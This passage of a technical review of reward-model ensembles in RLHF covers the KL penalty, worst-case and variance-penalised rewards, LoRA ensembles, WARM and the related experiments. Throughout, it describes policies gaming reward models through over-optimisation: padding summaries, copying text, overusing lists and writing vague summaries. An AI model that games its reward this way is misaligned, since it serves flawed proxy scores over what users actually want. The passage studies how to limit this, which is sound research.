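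The measure of success also matters, because comparing two excellent responses may improve the final choice while adding almost nothing to accuracy on typical pairs. Gleave and Irving measured only accuracy, so they could not have detected this benefit. Rahtz and colleagues had already found that a reward model's error on held-out data poorly predicted how well the agent using it performed.

The simulated raters probably made the task easier. Their answers came from a reward model fitted to human preference data and built on Gemini Pro, a much larger model from the same family as Gemini Nano. The answers varied randomly, as the Bradley-Terry rule assumes, so they included inconsistent choices but no effects of fatigue, misunderstanding or shortcuts such as rewarding copied text. The same simulator also judged the final responses, so a selection rule that taught the reward model the simulator's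 peculiarities would have scored well whether or not people would have liked the results. But noisy human labels can't be the whole reason for the 2022 failure, because the correlation between disagreement and error was weak with synthetic labels too.

Batch size may be the largest practical obstacle. Dwaracherla and colleagues updated the reward model after every 32 answers, so each batch of queries reflected nearly everything learned so far. Each query in a batch also had its own random prompt, so repeats were unlikely. A simulator can answer immediately, but people need time, and checking their work takes longer still. At one round of 32 labels a day, collecting 60,000 labels would take 1,875 rounds, or about five years. Stiennon and colleagues had switched to large batches to improve the quality of human labels. A system using batches that large has to choose thousands of comparisons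 before it sees any of the answers, so its estimates of uncertainty are out of date by the end of the batch.

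## Language models: using ensembles to limit over-optimisation

Choosing comparisons with Gleave and Irving's ensemble worked no better than choosing them at random. From 2023, researchers training language models instead used ensembles to change the reward that the policy learns to maximise, usually by lowering it for responses on which the reward models disagree. The 2017 control system also trained its agent on several reward models, but it averaged their predictions and used disagreement only to choose queries.

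Ensembles have worked better for limiting over-optimisation. In the main experiments, policies optimised against an ensemble usually outperformed those optimised against a single reward model. However, plain averaging produced much of the gain, and no way of combining the members removed the errors they all shared.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Developers of language models often keep the reward model fixed while they train the policy. The policy can then exploit the reward model's errors, as Atari agents did with frozen reward models in 2018. Beyond some point, the predicted reward keeps rising while the true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

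Finding that point requires measuring true quality throughout training, and having people do this would be expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labels the comparisons used to train a smaller proxy reward model. The policy optimises the proxy, and the gold model scores the policy's responses. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rises roughly with the square root of the policy's Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from its starting point, then declines.

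The standard defence is a KL penalty, which makes it costly for the policy to leave its starting point. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, the policy $\pi$ receives

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the original policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become four times as likely to write a response, the penalty is $\beta\ln 4$, or about $1.39\beta$. It is the same whether the response is an improvement or exploits a flaw in the reward model. An ensemble can supply a more selective penalty if its members disagree mostly about the responses that exploit flaws.

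### Mean, worst-case and variance-penalised rewards

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining $M$ reward models. One is the mean reward, $R_{\text{mean}}$, which averages the models' scores $r_m(x,y)$.

The worst-case reward is the lowest score that any member gives:

$$R_{\text{worst}}=\min_m r_m(x,y).$$

The variance-penalised reward subtracts the members' variance, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, from the mean:

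$$R_{\text{var}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(r_m(x,y)-R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2.$$

Suppose three reward models give response A scores of 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, and give response B scores of 4.0, 3.5 and 0.0. The variance is about 0.007 for A and 3.17 for B.

| Combined reward | Response A | Response B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.50 | B |
| Worst case | 1.90 | 0.00 | A |
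| Variance penalty, $\lambda=0.5$ | 2.00 | 0.92 | A |
| Variance penalty, $\lambda=0.1$ | 2.00 | 2.18 | B |

With the variance penalty, the order changes at a weight of about 0.16. If B is a poor response that exploits a flaw in the first two models, the mean rewards the policy for writing it, while the worst-case reward does not, because the third model still scores it correctly. But if the third model is wrong, the worst-case reward ranks the better response lower. The variance penalty has the same drawback at $\lambda=0.5$. Its weight should also depend on the reward scale, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

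Another difficulty is that comparisons do not determine each reward model's zero point. Suppose the third model adds 3 to both of its scores, giving A 4.9 and B 3.0. It still scores A 1.9 points higher than B. But the lowest score is now 2.0 for A and 3.0 for B, so the worst-case reward is higher for B. With $\lambda=0.5$, the variance-penalised rewards are 2.10 for A and 3.42 for B, so that ranking reverses too. The mean reward is still 0.5 higher for B.

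Normalising each model once over the whole dataset, as in 2017, would not solve this, because the zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) added a small term to the training loss, proportional to $(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-))^2$, where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one. This pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero, which gives the ensemble members a common reference point.

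### Tests with a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues followed the gold-reward design with publicly available models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia language model. The proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble contained five copies of one pretrained model that differed only in the last layer's random starting weights and the order of the training data. All five learned from the same responses to 46,000 prompts.

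To imitate disagreement between human raters, Coste and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment with 25% of the labels flipped.

They optimised the rewards with two methods. The first, best-of-n sampling, generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. They used up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. The second, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves the policy in small steps.

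In best-of-n sampling with the 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy labels (the paper's abstract gives 70%). The mean, worst-case and variance-penalised rewards all achieved gains of about this size, so averaging seems to account for much of the improvement. The worst-case and variance-penalised rewards showed no over-optimisation, while the mean over-optimised when the labels were noisy. These two more cautious rewards therefore mattered most when label errors had made the ensemble members less reliable.

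Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case and variance-penalised rewards reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of $\beta=0.01$ eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which restricted the policy enough to lower its final score.

The cautious rewards seem to have helped by discouraging the policy from moving towards responses on which the reward models disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance across members grew by about 2.5 times during PPO when the policy optimised the mean, but by only about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty with $\lambda=0.1$. Increasing the ensemble from three to four members improved performance noticeably, but adding a fifth made little difference in most cases. The gains also persisted with the 1.3-billion-parameter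 reward models, which were about as large as the policy.

These experiments can't show how ensembles cope with systematic human errors, which every member would learn. The labels were flipped at random, so each member may memorise the mistakes differently, and averaging reduces errors that differ between members. The gold model also defines quality here, so its faults count as correct. Most of the PPO comparisons used a single seed, although the main ones averaged results over three.

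### Members with separate pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used labels from human raters to test whether an ensemble's members need different pretraining. They pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The versions differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. From these, they could build five-member ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds, and others whose members shared a pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds.

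The experiment bears on Gleave and Irving's conjecture that shared pretraining makes ensemble members too similar. All 25 models performed almost equally well on held-back comparisons. On summaries of Reddit posts, for example, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed more clearly when the researchers used them to select responses. Given 16 candidate summaries, two models with different pretraining chose different winners more than half the time. Models also scored the selected responses higher if they shared pretraining with the model that selected them. Shared pretraining therefore led to shared overestimates, even in larger models.

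A simple formula describes the effect on an average. If each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the mean has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\right).$$

Five members with uncorrelated errors reduce the typical error by 55%. At a correlation of $\rho = 0.8$, they reduce it by only 8%, and even an unlimited number of members would reduce it by only 11%. Separate pretraining helps to the extent that it lowers $\rho$.

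On the Reddit summaries, the researchers used the largest reward models to choose the best of several responses. They then measured how often a still larger reward model rated the chosen response above an ordinary one from the starting policy. For single reward models, this happened 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging the scores of five models with the same pretraining raised the rate to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90%. More than half of the gain came from varying the pretraining.

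The larger reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensemble, so it could have made the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. On the summaries, separate pretraining again led to significantly better selection. On a dialogue task, both kinds of ensemble beat single models, but the two kinds did not differ significantly. In reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's judgements revealed more reward hacking than the larger reward model's scores had, so evaluating with a model trained on the same data can evidently understate the problem.

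Eisenstein and colleagues tried combining rewards by the mean, the median, the minimum and the mean minus one standard deviation, and found that the choice mattered less than it had for Coste and colleagues. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the others. The more cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on the Reddit summaries. This is compatible with the results of Coste and colleagues, who found the clearest benefit from caution with noisy labels and a reward model of just 44 million parameters. Small or badly trained members vary more, so a penalty on variance has more to correct.

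### Errors that every member shares

Even with separate pretraining, the ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against the ensembles and against their individual members, then looked for changes in the text the policies produced.

- In the dialogue task, the share of answers that contained a list rose to about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its members. Among the human comparisons, it was about 8% for preferred and rejected answers alike.
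- The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the posts. People had preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying, but training exaggerated both preferences far beyond anything in the data.
- In a task that rewarded factual consistency, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers. A vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

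Every ensemble member scored the text higher after these changes, so disagreement between members did not reveal the problem. In the last task, ensembles improved results only slightly, and pretraining the members separately made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues think the goal was narrow enough for every model to reward the same simple strategy.

They suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data. An optimised policy can reach a region where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They add that epistemic neural networks, which were used for the successful query selection in 2024, may have the same weakness.

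The correlation between errors in the formula above can therefore vary with the responses that an ensemble scores. It may be low on ordinary responses and high on the responses that optimisation finds. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes from the earlier studies that using different seeds or different models does not guarantee different errors in the region that a policy reaches.

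### The cost of several large reward models

In 2017 an ensemble took up almost no memory. The reward models for the robotics tasks had two layers of 64 units. With 100 inputs, such a network has 10,689 parameters, so three have about 32,000 and take up about 128 kilobytes at four bytes per parameter.

Language models are millions of times larger than these early reward models. The weights of Gemma 3's 27-billion-parameter model take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Five reward models of that size would need 270 gigabytes for their weights, plus working memory for training or scoring, and every response would have to pass through all five.

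Reward models can be smaller than the policy. Five copies of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model would have contained 30 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion in its largest policy. But larger reward models tend to be more accurate, and the memory used for an ensemble could instead hold a single larger model. Coste and colleagues point out that someone has to pretrain the larger model, whereas an ensemble needs only more fine-tuning of an existing one. That argument does not apply to ensembles whose members are pretrained separately, which are the most effective kind but require the most compute.

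Researchers have proposed several cheaper designs. The figures below assume five members, 7 billion parameters per full model and two bytes per parameter.

| Design | Memory for weights | Passes through a full-size network per response | Members' scores available |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 14 GB | 1 | No |
| Five full reward models | 70 GB | 5 | Yes |
| One shared backbone, five output layers | About 14 GB | 1 | Yes |
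| One shared backbone, five adapters | About 14.2 GB | 5 | Yes |
| One model with averaged weights | 14 GB | 1 | No |

### Shared backbones

The smallest design that still produces several scores uses one network, the backbone, with several output layers called heads. If the backbone represents a response with 4,096 numbers, each extra head adds only 4,097 parameters.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three such heads with three complete reward models of 1.3 billion parameters. A 6.7-billion-parameter gold model scored the results of PPO. Both designs avoided much of the over-optimisation seen with a single reward model and reached similar gold scores. The version with heads needed one pass through the training data, while each full model needed three.

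This design gives up variety in how the members process text. All the heads use the same 4,096 numbers, so none of them can respond to a difference that the backbone does not encode. The 2024 reward functions built on Gemini Nano have the same limit. Sharing a backbone did little harm in one experiment with three members, where gold scores were similar, but those members would have shared their pretraining anyway. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites another comparison, in which ensembles of adapters were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of heads.

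### Low-rank adapters

An adapter allows each member to alter the backbone's internal layers without storing a new copy of them. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the original weight matrix $W$ stays frozen and each member $m$ learns a small correction:

$$W_m=W+B_mA_m.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, $A_m$ is 16 × 4,096 and $B_m$ is 4,096 × 16, so the correction contains only about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. This saves memory but little scoring time, because each member's corrections produce different values inside the network, so each member requires a separate pass.

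Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, built a five-member ensemble this way. The ensemble had 1.25% as many trainable parameters as the full model when the backbone was Llama 2 7B, and 4.53% as many with a much smaller backbone. Every $B_m$ is zero at the start of training, so all the members begin as the same pretrained network. They found that ordinary adapters remained too similar for their disagreement to be useful. The ensemble's uncertainty estimate rose quickly early in policy training, then did not distinguish good responses from those of an over-optimised policy.

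To keep the adapters apart, they stacked all the $A_m$ matrices into one matrix $A$ and encouraged a high value of

$$\frac{\lVert A\rVert_*}{\lVert A\rVert_F}.$$

The numerator, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in each independent direction. The denominator is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, and dividing by it keeps the overall size of the weights from affecting the result. For example, if two members each contribute one row and both rows are (1, 0), the stacked matrix has only one independent direction and the ratio is 1. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the matrix has two independent directions and the ratio is about 1.41.

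The policy's reward was the mean of the ensemble members' scores minus an uncertainty penalty, which was a multiple of their standard deviation. Training also used a separate KL penalty. In a summarisation test with a gold reward model and four seeds, training on the mean alone led to over-optimisation, even with the more varied adapters. Over-optimisation disappeared when the uncertainty penalty was added. The full method also beat training on a single, fully fine-tuned reward model in summarisation and in a question-answering task with Llama 2.

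The diversity term rewards differences between the adapters' weights, which may not produce useful differences in their errors. The published training loss compares only the members' average reward with the labels. One member could give a response +6 and another −4, and their average of +1 would fit the labels as well as two scores of +1. A wide spread might then reflect how training happened to divide the reward among the members rather than a lack of data. Training each member on the labels separately would remove this ambiguity. Zhai and colleagues note that computing the nuclear norm takes extra time and that the penalty could suppress unusual but good responses.

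### Averaging weights instead of predictions

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tuned several reward models and then averaged their weights to form a single network:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\phi_m.$$

Here $\phi_m$ is the full list of member $m$'s weights. After this step, scoring a response takes no more compute than with one reward model, although the developers still have to train all the members.

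Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally produces a useless network, because the same unit can have a different function in each. It works in WARM because all the members come from one pretrained model and stay close enough to it that networks with weights between theirs also perform well. WARM varies the order of the data, the learning rate and other settings, and how far into an earlier fine-tuning run each member starts. It can't combine separately pretrained members, which had given Eisenstein and colleagues their best results.

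When the members' weights are close together, averaging them gives nearly the same predictions as averaging the members' outputs. Ramé and colleagues explain the remaining difference with a simplified model in which each member learns to use a particular feature of the text with probability $p$. The feature's influence on a member's score is the product of two parts, one that detects the feature and one that gives it a weight in the output. A member has both parts if it learned the feature and neither if it did not.

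Averaging the members' predictions averages this product, so the feature keeps a share $p$ of its influence. Averaging the weights averages each part before multiplying them, so the share becomes $p\times p=p^2$. A feature that 90% of the members learned then keeps 81% of its influence, while one that only 20% learned keeps 4%. The ratio between these shares is about 20, compared with 4.5 when predictions are averaged. Features that few members learn often arise by chance during training, such as details that help one member memorise a wrong label.

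The experiments support this account. When Ramé and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels, the averaged network memorised fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble of predictions did, and it was more accurate on new kinds of summary. But by the same calculation, weight averaging does not reduce the influence of a feature that every member learned, because that feature has $p=1$. If every member has learned to favour long summaries, WARM will favour them too.

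In reinforcement learning on summaries, a policy trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. The same language model judged these comparisons and supplied the training labels, so the test could not detect a bias in those labels. Averaging more members delayed the collapse in quality but did not prevent it, and going from six to ten did not raise peak quality. WARM with two members also did better than a prediction ensemble of two. Ramé and colleagues did not train policies with larger prediction ensembles because of the computation required, so the results don't show whether WARM with six members would beat a prediction ensemble of six.

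Weight averaging also removes the disagreement between ensemble members. The averaged network produces only one score, so researchers cannot calculate a worst case or a variance across members, or use that variance to choose uncertain comparisons for people to label.

### Research in 2025 and 2026

Ensembles remain the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing such methods. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also uses ensemble uncertainty in policy training. But the evidence that ensembles limit over-optimisation comes largely from the experiments of 2023 and 2024, which recent papers cite.

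Much of the newer work looks for a substitute for ensembles. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) says that ensembles require too much computation when large models train on fresh responses. It proposes a single reward model with conformal prediction, which uses held-back examples to set error ranges that contain the truth at a chosen rate. Standard conformal guarantees assume that new inputs resemble the held-back examples, which becomes less true as a policy moves away from its starting point. Other methods listed by *RewardUQ* train one network to predict the mean and variance of the reward. That variance represents aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data such as inconsistent ratings, so it may stay low on unfamiliar text.

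*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for a reward model that predicts a whole distribution of rewards. One of the principles it uses, robust optimisation with a KL penalty, also clarifies how the older rules are related. If nature may shift the distribution of possible rewards in the worst direction but pays a price for moving it, the standard formula for the resulting reward is

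$$R_\eta=-\frac{1}{\eta}\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-\eta r}\big],$$

where a larger $\eta$ means more caution. As $\eta$ approaches 0, this becomes the mean. For small values it is approximately the mean minus $\eta/2$ times the variance, and as $\eta$ grows without limit it becomes the lowest possible reward. Treating the three scores from the earlier example as equally likely and setting $\eta=1$ gives about 2.00 for response A and 1.05 for response B. The formula provides a principled way to choose between the rules, but it can only use the uncertainty it receives. If every plausible reward in the distribution is too high, so is the result.

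### Evidence of use in released models

The clearest public evidence of production use is for weight averaging. Google DeepMind reports that it trained Gemma 3, a family of openly available models, partly using "weight averaged reward models" trained on human feedback, and cites WARM as the method. Its account of this training doesn't give the number of models averaged or compare the result with a single reward model, so it doesn't show how much the averaging helped.

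There appears to be no comparable public evidence that a laboratory has trained a released language model on a worst-case or variance-penalised reward. Laboratories publish few details about their reward models, so some may use these methods without reporting it. Gemma 3 also learned from the results of running code and from known answers to mathematical problems. Those rewards don't depend on a model of human preferences, so an ensemble could help in a smaller share of the training.
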